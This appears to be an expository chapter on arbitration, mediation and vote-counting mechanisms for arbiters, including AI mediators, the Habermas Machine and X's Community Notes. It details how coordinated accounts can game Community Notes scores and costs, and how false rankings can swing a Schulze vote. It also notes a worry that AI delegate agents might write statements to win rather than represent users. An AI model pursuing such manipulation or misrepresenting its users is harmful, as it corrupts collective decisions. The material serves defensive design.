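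Farber published a model of final-offer arbitration in 1980. In *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983), Brams and Merrill independently worked out the conditions under which each side has a single best offer. In this model, the arbiter considers some award z fair and picks the offer closer to it. The parties don't know z, but they agree on how likely each value is.

Let h be the claimant's offer, l the respondent's, and m the midpoint between them. The respondent wins if z falls below m, which happens with probability F(m). The average award is therefore

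l × F(m) + h × (1 − F(m)).

If the claimant raises h by a dollar, it gains a dollar in every case it wins, which is worth 1 − F(m) on average. But the midpoint also rises by fifty cents, so the claimant loses a few cases it would have won, and each of those costs it the whole gap h − l. The average cost is (h − l) × f(m)/2, where f(m) is the probability density of z at the midpoint. At the claimant's best offer, the gain and the cost are equal. For the respondent, the same reasoning gives F(m) = (h − l) × f(m)/2. Both conditions can hold only if F(m) is one half, so the midpoint must be the median of z, and the gap must be

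h − l = 1/f(m).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the mean is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the gap between the two offers is σ√(2π), or about 2.5σ. If the parties expect z to be normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the offers are about 125 and 75, a gap of about 50.

The table shows what the claimant can expect from other offers if the respondent stays at 75.

| Claimant's offer | Chance of winning | Average award, final-offer | Award, splitting the difference |
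|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 65% | 97.6 | 92.5 |
| 125 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 140 | 35% | 98.0 | 107.5 |
| 175 | 11% | 85.6 | 125 |

Requiring the arbiter to choose one of the two offers makes asking for 175 a bad mistake, though it is very profitable when the arbiter splits the difference. Brams and Merrill doubted, however, that this rule makes the parties converge, as intended. They found that the best offers are at least two standard deviations apart for most common distributions of the figure the arbiter considers fair. The award also misses that figure by about 13 on average when the offers are 125 and 75.

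#### What the model assumes

The calculation assumes that the parties are arguing over one quantity, that both care only about the average award, and that they hold the same accurate beliefs about the arbiter. In practice, cautious parties make milder offers, and optimistic ones make offers further apart. The calculation also assumes that the offers don't affect the arbiter's view. An AI arbiter can come close to meeting this condition if it works out and records its figure before it opens the offers.

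#### What changes when the arbiter is predictable

An AI arbiter may be much more predictable than a human one. If the parties can predict its view with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 20, their offers move closer together, to about 105 and 95. The average error falls in proportion, from 13 to less than 3. If both parties know exactly what the arbiter thinks, a case Vincent Crawford analysed in 1979, final-offer arbitration leads to the same result as conventional arbitration.

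The arbiter's predictability removes most of the rule's disadvantages, but the offers converge on the judgment both sides expect, whether or not it is right. If a model's estimate for a certain kind of injury is 70 when the correct figure is 100, both sides will make offers near 70, and their near-agreement will make the award look uncontroversial.

The problem is worse if only one side can predict the arbiter, perhaps because it has rehearsed the case on a simulator like the American Arbitration Association's. Suppose the claimant expects the respondent to offer 75 and has learned that the arbiter thinks the case is worth 110. The claimant can ask for 144 and win, because 144 is 34 away from 110 and 75 is 35 away. In conventional arbitration, the same knowledge would not have changed the award. An arbiter that uses final offers therefore has a strong reason to give both parties equal access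 to anything that predicts its decisions.

### What happened in practice

Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, studied police pay in New Jersey, where arbitration was mandatory if the union and the employer could not agree. They concluded that the arbitrators were impartial and applied the same standards in final-offer cases as in conventional arbitration. Unions won a high proportion of the final-offer cases because they made cautious offers, and the pay rises they received were lower on average than under conventional arbitration.

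In the first row of the table, for example, a claimant who asks for 110 wins 65% of the time but receives slightly less on average than one who asks for 125. Win rates are therefore a poor measure of neutrality under this rule. An AI arbiter that tried to equalize them would reward the side that made the more extreme offers.

In *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, Ashenfelter and Dahl used eighteen years of New Jersey cases to study the effect of hiring an expert, such as a lawyer. A party did significantly better with an expert, but the gain disappeared if the other side also hired one. Each side therefore has a reason to hire an expert, even though both end up worse off by the fees if they both do. Cheap AI advisers could reduce that waste if both sides have equally good ones.

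In the field, parties settle much more often when the fallback is final-offer arbitration than when it is conventional arbitration, according to Bazerman and Farber in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*. But places that use different rules may differ in other ways too. Dickinson (2014) notes in *Alternative dispute resolution* that one procedure may receive the harder disputes, and that procedures with the same name may follow different rules.

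Baseball is an unusually favourable setting for arbitration because player statistics and similar players' contracts are public, so neither side has many secrets. Even there, a study by Amy Farmer and colleagues found that inexperienced negotiators made more optimistic offers than experienced ones.

#### Laboratory experiments

Most laboratory results contradict the field evidence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) had pairs of people bargain over money. They replaced the arbitrator with random draws from a fixed distribution, so that the underlying uncertainty was the same under each rule. Disputes were at least as common under final-offer arbitration as under comparable conventional arbitration. Dorobiala and colleagues put the difference at 10 percentage points. Disputes were much rarer when there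 was no arbitration and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree.

That experiment was flawed because the two groups may have formed different ideas about how uncertain the arbitrator was. People in the conventional condition saw a list of the arbitrator's past views, while people in the final-offer condition saw past offers and which one had won. *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004) gave everyone the same list of 100 past views. In that study, 48 pairs of students bargained for 20 rounds of two minutes each. Disputes were again less common under conventional arbitration, although the difference was not statistically significant in every analysis.

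Dickinson attributes the difference to optimism. In related experiments, the arbitrator's view averaged 500, but the party that wanted a high number expected 524 and the party that wanted a low one expected 466. Optimism can prevent agreement, but it is less clear that it makes final offers worse than conventional arbitration. If the arbitrator's view has a standard deviation of 60, the model predicts offers of 425 and 575. A party that expects the arbitrator's view to average 524 would then expect an award of about 523 under final offers, almost the same as under conventional arbitration. The offers would have to be further apart for optimism to explain the difference.

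The timing of negotiations may matter more than optimism. Dorobiala and colleagues noticed that in earlier experiments, people negotiated first and submitted final offers only if the talks failed. Under the American Arbitration Association's default rules, the parties instead exchange offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves them time to negotiate knowing both offers.

They tested both versions with 204 students and 1,530 negotiations. One party knew whether its case was strong or weak, and the other knew only that one case in three was strong. The parties settled in 59% of negotiations under conventional arbitration, 44% under final offers with talks beforehand, and 63% under final offers with talks afterwards. The difference between 59% and 63% was not statistically significant, but both were clearly higher than 44%.

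Another experiment, reported in Kritikos's *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, supports final-offer arbitration. Without arbitration, about 10% of negotiations ended in dispute. Conventional arbitration raised this to a third, while final-offer arbitration raised it only slightly and doubled the share of equal splits to 80%.

Taken together, the experiments don't show that final-offer arbitration produces more settlements than a conventional arbiter who ignores the parties' figures. The case for final-offer arbitration is stronger if those figures could otherwise influence the arbiter. An arbiter that uses it should collect the offers early, show them to both sides, and leave time for talks.

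With very little extra work, an AI arbiter could also give both parties a non-binding estimate before deciding. Dickinson's review reports that such recommendations reduced disputes in the laboratory, even when they had no effect on the later award, probably because they corrected overconfidence.

### When both offers are bad

In final-offer arbitration, the arbiter may have to choose between two unreasonable offers. Stevens was especially worried about disputes with several issues, where the arbiter must accept one side's whole package and could face "two extreme positions, each of which was unworkable". The arbiter could instead choose issue by issue, so that one side might win on wages and the other on sick leave.

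Powers argues that parties make milder offers when the arbiter chooses between whole packages than when it decides issue by issue. He analyses two issues that both parties value equally in money, with an arbiter that picks the package closer to its own view in straight-line distance. If the arbiter's view of each issue has a standard deviation of 20 and the correlation between the two is 0.5, his formula implies that each side should make offers about 22 from the mean on each issue, compared with 25 under issue-by-issue decisions. With packages, an outrageous demand on one issue could lose a party the other issue too.

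This answers Stevens's concern only if the parties calculate well. An angry or badly advised party may still file an absurd offer, and the opponent can then win with one only slightly less absurd. According to Dickinson's review, losers also tend to find final-offer awards hard to accept, which matters if the parties have to keep working together.

Some variants give the arbiter more freedom. In tri-offer arbitration, it may choose a neutral fact-finder's recommendation instead of either offer. Combined arbitration (Brams and Merrill, *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, 1986) uses the final-offer rule if the arbiter's view lies between the two offers, and otherwise awards the arbiter's own figure. A claimant then gains nothing by raising its offer when the arbiter's figure is already higher, because it would have received that figure anyway. Under a bell-shaped distribution, this makes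 the best offers converge on the median.

In Dickinson's experiment, however, offers under combined arbitration did not differ significantly from those under ordinary final-offer arbitration, and disputes were at least as common. His subjects either didn't see the better strategy or didn't trust their opponents to follow it. AI agents might do better, but nobody appears to have tested this. For now, the fact-finder's option is a simpler protection against two bad offers.

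### What a neutral party can't extract

Final-offer arbitration depends on the power to impose a result. A mediator lacks that power, because either side can walk away. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and seller can both walk away, each privately knows what the item is worth to them, and neither is sure a deal would benefit both, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every mutually beneficial deal without an outside subsidy.

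Their theorem concerns a seller who owns something and a buyer who might want it. Each knows their own value but only the likely range of the other's, and the ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. One would like a procedure with four properties:

- The sale happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Honesty is each side's best policy on average, given that the other is honest. (This is a weaker demand than strategyproofness.)
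- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can have all four properties. A buyer who values the item highly can pretend to value it less to get a lower price, and a seller who values it little can pretend to value it more to get a higher one. To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure has to reward both for telling the truth, and the gains from trade aren't large enough to pay for both rewards.

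Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the item sells at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. In the standard equilibrium, a buyer with value v bids ⅔v + 8.3, and a seller with value c asks for ⅔c + 25. If the seller's value is 40 and the buyer's is 60, the seller asks for 51.7 and the buyer bids 48.3, so they don't trade, although a sale would have created a gain of 20. They trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. This loses 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the total gains, because the lost sales are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure with the other three properties can capture more of the gains in this case.

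A more intelligent mediator can't get around the theorem by asking better questions, but it may be able to change the conditions the theorem assumes. An outside body can pay a subsidy, or evidence can reveal what the item is worth to each side. If the parties have no right to walk away, as in compulsory arbitration, a procedure can again be efficient and encourage truthful claims, though some parties will regret having had to take part.

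#### Lying about the alternative to a deal

John Nash proposed in 1950 that a fair agreement is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains, with each gain measured against what that party would get without a deal. Proportional fairness maximises a similar product when the parties would get nothing without a deal.

Suppose A and B are dividing $100 and care only about money. If A's fallback is a and B's is b, the Nash solution gives A (100 + a − b)/2. Each dollar A adds to its claimed fallback therefore gains it 50 cents, just as when an arbiter splits the difference. If both fallbacks are truly $20, honest parties get $50 each. If A claims a fallback of $40, A gets $60 and B gets $40. But if both claim $60, the arbiter concludes that no deal can satisfy them, and each is left with $20.

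The parties can also lie about their attitude to risk. The Nash solution gives less to a party that is afraid of ending up with nothing, so that party gains by hiding its fear. Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that when the parties are dividing a single good and cannot claim to enjoy risk, each does best by claiming to be indifferent to it. If both do this and their fallbacks are equal, they get equal shares, whatever their real attitudes to risk.

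An arbiter that uses the Nash solution should therefore judge each party's fallback from evidence, such as a written offer from another buyer or the usual court award, instead of the party's own statement. It should probably not ask about risk at all.

### When an AI mediates a dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a language model as mediator in a simulated dispute over an online purchase. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. The sellers were 164 people recruited online, and GPT-4o played every buyer. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. One version of GPT-5 decided when the AI mediator should step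 in, and a larger version wrote its messages.

Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each mattered. The buyer's points were fixed, with 57 on the refund. The mediator could see both sets of points and use them to suggest trades, such as a refund in exchange for removing a review.

The AI mediator suggested trades at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI's messages, but not after the human mediators' messages. When the two sides cared about different things, the AI seemed to help them reach more valuable deals than the human mediators did, though this result was only marginally significant for the two sides combined. Talks failed in 47% of cases with the AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

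The experiment provides very little evidence about insincere parties, because Hale and Gratch took the sellers' stated preferences as true and used them to calculate both the results and the sellers' bonuses. A seller who claimed to care most about something easy to win would have scored well and earned more. Even honest statements were not very stable. When the sellers restated their preferences afterwards, their answers correlated only moderately with their first ones (0.58).

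The mediator's main strength may also be the easiest thing to exploit. A seller might not mind removing the review but still put 50 points on keeping it. If the mediator relies on that score, it will treat the removal as a major concession and may suggest that the buyer give up part of the refund in return. This is the same lie as in the two-goods example, where B pretended to want what A wanted most. A follow-up experiment could test this exploit by assigning people true preferences, paying them based on those preferences, and letting them tell the mediator whatever they liked.

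### Group statements and the Habermas Machine

Mediation can also involve a whole group looking for a position its members can share. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes such positions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The system then combines the predicted rankings as votes, usually with the Schulze method, and shows the group the winner or a few leading drafts. The members rank what they see and write criticisms, and the system uses these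 to produce revised drafts.

In the 2024 study, participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. But they had little reason to lie, since no real decision depended on the result. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people give sincere opinions and that strategic ones could skew its statements.

Under the Schulze method, people can sometimes make their favorite draft win by ranking the others falsely. The method compares the drafts in pairs. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it disregards the narrowest of the three victories. Suppose that in a group of seven, three people prefer B, then A, then C; two prefer A, then B, then C; and two prefer C, then A, then B. If everyone is honest, A wins because it beats B by 4 to 3 and C by 5 to 2. Now suppose the three who prefer B falsely rank A last.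 C then beats A by 5 to 2, and B still beats C by 5 to 2. A still beats B, but only by 4 to 3, so the method disregards that victory and B wins. In the Habermas Machine, people could submit a false ranking when they rank the drafts. They could also try to influence the result earlier, by writing a paragraph that leads the second model to predict the false ranking.

Rankings offer some protection because a furious objection counts no more than a mild one. Tessler and colleagues point out that a system that added up the strength of people's preferences would be more open to participants who overstate them. But in the 2024 study, the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight after the round of criticism. People who noticed this might pose as dissenters at that stage, though nobody has shown that this would work.

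Tessler and colleagues suggest that researchers deliberately attack the system, work out what a rational liar would do, look for ways to detect insincere opinions, and design rules that encourage honesty. They also suggest combining rankings in a way that allows for some people lying. The paper doesn't test any of these remedies. Detection looks the least promising, because a sincere extremist and a moderate pretending to be one can write the same paragraph. Attacking the system is the natural place to start, since the results would show which of the other remedies are worth pursuing.

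One of their proposals for improving accuracy could make lying easier. They suggest showing participants the rankings that the model predicts for them, so that people can correct mistakes. But a participant who sees how each change of wording alters the prediction can keep rewriting the paragraph until it produces the most useful false ranking. The arbiter could reduce this risk by limiting the number of corrections.

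Opinions can also be inaccurate when nobody is lying. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent people. Each agent interviews its user, writes opinions in the user's name, and proposes and ranks group statements. Low and colleagues worried that agents would write statements to win rather than to represent their users, but designs that separated writing from ranking did no better in their comparison.

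When agents wrote users' opinions on their own, the results were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agents at any time, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had revised one. An arbiter that accepts opinions from agents should therefore ask each person to confirm the opinion before counting it.

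## Protecting votes and ratings from coordinated groups

If an arbiter decides by counting votes, someone who controls ten accounts has ten votes, even under a strategyproof rule. An organizer can have the same effect by calling on a crowd of real people to vote the same way, a tactic called brigading.

X designed Community Notes to resist both. It also publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so researchers can test how well the design works.

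### What Community Notes decides

Volunteer contributors write the notes, usually a sentence or two with links to sources. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and these ratings determine whether X displays it. The decision affects the post's author, whose claim may be publicly corrected, and anyone with a stake in whether people believe it. Meta, TikTok and Google have launched similar systems.

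Most Community Notes never appear. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025 in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). Of these, 7.9% had helpful status, 4.0% were rated not helpful, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at X.

### How the bridging algorithm works

A bridging algorithm is a scoring method that rewards agreement among people who usually disagree. X's version predicts the rating that each contributor u gives each note n:

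predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n).

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The other terms are as follows.

- μ is the average level of ratings across the whole system.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
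- i_n is the note's helpfulness score, meaning the support that the other terms don't explain.

To appear on a post, a note generally needs a score above 0.40.

The algorithm infers all of these values from the ratings by finding the values that best predict them, without anyone labeling the raters as left or right. It also penalizes large values, and the penalty on the helpfulness score is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). Suppose all of a note's raters come from one side and all find it helpful. The note may be good, or it may just please that side, and the ratings fit both explanations. Because of the unequal penalties, the algorithm attributes more of the support to viewpoint, so the score stays low.

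The table applies the equation to a note with 70 ratings, which is about average. The raters have average leniency and are at 0.5 or −0.5 on the viewpoint scale, unless the table gives another position.

| Ratings on the note | Score |
|---|---|
| 35 from each side, all "helpful" | 0.57 |
| 35 "helpful" from one side, 35 "not helpful" from the other | 0.14 |
| 70 from one side, all "helpful" | 0.28 |
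| The same 70, plus 4 "helpful" from the other side (at −0.4) | 0.42 |
| The same 70, plus 1 "not helpful" from further out on their own side (at 1.0) | 0.33 |

Unanimous support from one side leaves the note well below 0.40, however enthusiastic that side is. An ordinary majority vote would have approved it.

### How a group can fake agreement

The table also shows that when one side has hardly rated a note, a few votes from that side have a very large effect. This can be exploited because the algorithm infers an account's side only from its past ratings. Someone who controls several accounts can give them different rating histories and then have them all support the same note.

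Selvam and colleagues tested this in simulations on X's public data. They added 100 invented accounts, assigned each a viewpoint, and had each rate 100 existing notes roughly as a person with that viewpoint would. The algorithm then placed the accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 on the scale, so they looked like people with a wide range of opinions.

Next they estimated how few extra ratings would lift each note above 0.40, using only notes less than two weeks old because X locks the status of older ones. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median of 0.24, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten extra ratings. That figure assumes that the attacker has accounts anywhere from −1 to 1. It falls to 7.0% with the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached. Nearly all of these notes were mediocre. In the lowest-scoring quarter, fewer than ten extra ratings could lift at most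 1.0% of notes above 0.40, and none of those with scores low enough for "not helpful" status.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, as in the last row of the table. For a single note, the algorithm in effect draws a straight line through a chart of ratings against raters' viewpoints, and the score is the line's height at the centre. If all the ratings are high and come from raters near 0.5, the line is fairly flat. Adding a low rating from a rater at 1.0 makes the line slope steeply down towards that end, which raises it at the centre. This happens only when the earlier raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is more extreme. An arbiter that looks for manipulation only among a note's supporters could miss this tactic, and an honest critic could help a note without meaning to.

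### What an attack costs

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of changing one note's status by adding three amounts: the cost of a model that predicts how the algorithm will score notes, the cost of the accounts, and the cost of casting the votes. The model costs almost nothing. Each account needs a verified phone number, at about $3 a month, and each vote takes about ten seconds of work, worth $0.05 at California's minimum wage. For ten votes from ten accounts, this comes to

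$0 + (10 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50.

The $30.50 estimate is probably too low for a first attack because it leaves out the work of giving the accounts a history. Rating 100 notes by hand from each of ten accounts would add $50 at the same wage. Accounts must also be at least six months old before they can rate. For repeated attacks, though, the estimate is too high. Ten accounts that changed twenty notes in a month would cost $30 for the phone numbers and $10 for the votes, or $2 a note.

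None of these sums would deter a political campaign or a company with a reputation to protect. The formula is more useful for comparing defences, because it shows that accounts make up nearly all of the cost. Making votes slightly more tedious to cast will therefore achieve little, but forcing the attacker to hold many more accounts could achieve a lot.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

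#### Identity checks

Stricter identity checks make each account harder to obtain, but they also exclude honest people who can't pass them. If X required contributors to prove who they are, it would undermine the anonymity meant to protect them from retaliation. Identity checks also don't prevent brigading, because the participants are real people.

#### Higher thresholds

X could raise the 0.40 threshold or require more ratings before it displays a note. Attackers would then need more votes, but so would honest notes, and raters already struggle to agree on divisive subjects. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that a late update of 24,000 ballots included no votes for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. One post got 4.6 million views. The claim was demonstrably false, and dozens of people wrote notes to correct it, but none reached consensus, according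 to DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*.

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes and attribute the undermoderation of polarizing content to the system's design. Having notes rejected may also drive volunteers away. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that people write more notes after X publishes one of theirs, so a system that publishes few notes gives its writers little encouragement.

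When raters can't agree, the post stays uncorrected, which is usually what its author wanted. A rule that requires agreement is therefore not neutral when raters disagree. An arbiter should choose deliberately what happens then, and it may want to pass important cases to someone else. Chuai and colleagues suggest that professional fact-checkers take the lead on high-stakes or politically charged posts.

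#### Detecting correlated raters

X also looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate a note's score without them to see how much the score changes. Detection makes it harder for a group to cut its cost to $2 a note by reusing accounts, because each note it attacks with the same accounts makes the pattern clearer.

But honest people can also rate in similar patterns. Fans of the same commentator see the same posts at about the same time and probably rate many notes alike. If the arbiter discards their ratings, they lose their say because they share habits. Recalculating the score without the suspicious ratings is gentler, since the arbiter has to act only if the result changes.

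#### Sampling the raters

The most promising defence stops attackers from choosing which notes their accounts rate. Suppose only a random 1% of contributors can rate each note. An attacker who needs ten votes must then control about 1,000 accounts, because on average only ten of them will be in the sample. The phone numbers for those accounts cost $3,000 instead of $30, while the ten votes still cost $0.50. Selvam and colleagues use this reasoning to calculate a hundredfold increase in the cost of an attack.

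With 1,000 accounts, the attacker would get at least ten into the sample only a little more than half the time. To be 95% sure, it would need about 1,570 accounts. But these figures apply only if the attacker still needs ten votes. Scores are generally easier to change on notes with fewer ratings, so if the sample contains only a handful of honest raters, two or three hostile votes might be enough. The arbiter therefore has to invite enough people to produce a stable score.

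X chose a version that asks some contributors for ratings, through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed, and recalculates each note's score from these solicited ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the ordinary score, X doesn't display the note. Selvam and colleagues prefer this to the other defences because it neither stops anyone from rating nor slows the process down. However, solicited raters may know less about the subject than people who found the note themselves, so a good note on a technical question could fail. The paper gives no figures for how often this happens.

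### Suppressing a note is a different problem

As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the sampling check can stop a note from appearing but can't rescue a good one that a group has voted down. Two of X's other safeguards have the same limit. One requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The other recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and makes a note wait for more ratings if its score is then too low.

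Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied suppression with simulated data. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, matched the pattern of ratings to X's, and ran X's open-source algorithm on the simulated ratings. Because they had set each note's true helpfulness, they could count the algorithm's mistakes. They then made some raters dishonest. These raters rated helpful notes with a particular political leaning as if they were unhelpful, and rated all other notes normally.

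When about 5% of raters were dishonest, the targeted notes began to do worse than the others. At about 20%, none of the helpful notes in the targeted group appeared, while notes with the opposite leaning were hardly affected. If the honest raters were polarised or rated mainly one side's notes, a much smaller dishonest group could do nearly as much damage. In the worst case, 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

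The algorithm tries to filter out bad raters by removing people whose ratings match the final result less than two thirds of the time. In a separate test, Truong and colleagues had dishonest raters vote down all helpful notes, without coordinating. The filter caught most of them when they were few, but at about 12% of all raters they began to change the results. Their ratings then matched the results, so the filter no longer removed them. Any arbiter that judges voters by the outcomes they helped produce has this weakness.

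#### How far the simulation applies to X

A group's effect on a particular note depends on the share of that note's ratings that are dishonest. The simulated notes had about 92 ratings each, so 5% to 20% is only about 5 to 18 dishonest ratings per note, similar to the number Selvam and colleagues found sufficient to push many notes up. Twenty percent of all raters would be far more people than any known campaign has mobilised. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, count about 1.3 million people who have rated at least one note, and 20% of them would be 260,000.

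The simulation underestimates the danger in one respect, because it scatters dishonest raters at random across all the notes. On X, a group can concentrate on one note, so it could dominate that note's ratings even if it were a tiny fraction of all contributors.

In other respects, the simulation probably overstates the threat. Truong and colleagues tested the scoring formula and the filter, but the production system also uses the reasons raters can attach to their ratings, and it has correlated-rater detection, which could catch a group that keeps voting down the same notes. Even with no dishonest raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes in the baseline simulation, so manipulation doesn't account for all of the missing notes. The 5% to 20% range is best read as a warning about the core formula, not as an estimate of how many people it would take to defeat X's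 system.

#### Giving more weight to better raters

The standard formula gives all raters equal influence on a note's score after adjusting for their viewpoint and leniency. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes multiplying i_n in the equation by a number for each rater that measures how closely their ratings follow the quality of the notes, after adjusting for viewpoint. Someone who rates at random or always votes with their own side gets a low number and has less influence.

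They fitted this model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most people's influence barely changed. The lowest 1% of raters had less than half the usual weight, and the highest 1% had about one and a half times the usual weight. Weight was almost unrelated to how partisan a rater was, so the method doesn't seem to work by reducing the influence of strongly partisan raters.

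Goyal and colleagues then simulated 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters, whose members gave the lowest rating to highly rated notes from the other side. By their measure, the targeted notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less than under the standard formula, so the method weakens suppression but does not stop it. It could also speed up decisions, because it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. But that test compared early scores with the same model's later ones, so it measured how quickly the scores settle, not whether they are right.

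The method is weakest against a patient attacker. Someone who rates honestly for a year and then lies about only a few notes will have a good record when the lies begin. Goyal and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent behaviour, which would shorten the time such a person could lie with full influence, but they haven't tested it.

### What has happened on X

There is some evidence of real attempts to suppress notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to try to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts as unhelpful and wrote their own notes, sometimes in identical words, to say that no correction was needed. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during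 the election.

An unusually high proportion of the notes the accounts targeted lost their helpful status. Indicator infers that even a small group can be fairly effective, although notes on prominent politicians' posts during an election would attract opposition anyway. Nobody knows who ran the accounts. Indicator says their arguments weren't always wrong, so some of the notes they opposed may have deserved to lose that status.

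Other groups have organised in the open. In March 2025, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate a note on one of its own X posts as unhelpful. The note corrected an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drug use. It gained helpful status about three hours after the post went up and lost it about a day after the appeal, according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). CJR found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and one other. *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024), from the conservative outlet The Federalist, makes a similar accusation about the Harris campaign's Discord server. It quotes a user who described blocking unwelcome notes as a goal for volunteers, but the quote doesn't show that anyone succeeded.

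Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 13,202 of them (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Displaying a note attracts new raters. The number of ratings rose by 39% immediately after a note appeared, and by about 90% for notes that later disappeared. People who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, and people who usually disagreed became more hostile.

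Chuai and colleagues attribute many of the disappearances to polarised or strategic rating rather than to poor notes. They base this partly on finding that the vanished notes' scores rose considerably when they removed ratings from people who usually disagreed with the notes' writers. But removing a note's likeliest critics will tend to raise its score whether or not those critics are right. Some notes may also have appeared too early, based on a few ratings, and then failed when more people saw them. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. The 30.2% therefore measures how unstable the decisions are but doesn't show how many of them were manipulated.

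Some of that instability comes from a few very active people. Nudo and colleagues found that 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings. When they deleted the ratings of the ten most active and reran the algorithm, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their status. This doesn't suggest that the ten did anything wrong, as they may be the system's most dedicated volunteers. Limiting how much they can rate would leave even more notes without enough ratings. But an attacker who took over those ten accounts, or persuaded their owners to stop rating, would change thousands of decisions.

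### A procedure for arbiters that count votes

An arbiter that relies on votes or ratings should draw the judges for each case at random from everyone eligible. Suppose that 1,000 subscribers to a Telegram channel are among 1.3 million contributors. If anyone can vote on anything, all 1,000 can vote on the same case. A random sample of 100 contributors has only about a 7% chance of including even one of them. Group members may be keener than others to accept an invitation, so the arbiter should follow up with people who don't reply instead of filling their places with volunteers. If it also keeps open voting, it can use the sample as a check, as X does. The check should apply to removing decisions as well as approving them, so that a group can't remove a decision that the sampled judges support.

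The arbiter also needs to check that the judges are independent. It can look for people who agree across many cases more often than their viewpoints would predict, and it should apply the same test to every side. When it finds such a group, it should first recalculate the result without them. If the result is the same, it need not accuse anyone. If the result changes, the arbiter can ask a fresh sample of judges to decide, which protects the outcome without requiring proof that the group cheated. Panels of language models need this check too, since their errors may be correlated.

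A delay before a decision becomes final gives other people time to outvote a small group. An earlier version of X's documentation describes a 30-minute hold on notes that a model predicted would lose their helpful status. A longer hold would catch more mistakes, but false posts do much of their damage in the first few hours. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours already before a note appears. The right length depends on how easily the arbiter can undo a mistake. X can take down a bad note at any time, so a short hold makes sense. An arbiter that is about to pay out money or close someone's account should wait longer.

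The same caution should apply to reversals. In some cases, a note that gained its status at 0.40 keeps it until its score falls below 0.39, which is a very small margin if a handful of votes can move the score. A wider margin would make displayed notes more stable but bad ones harder to remove.

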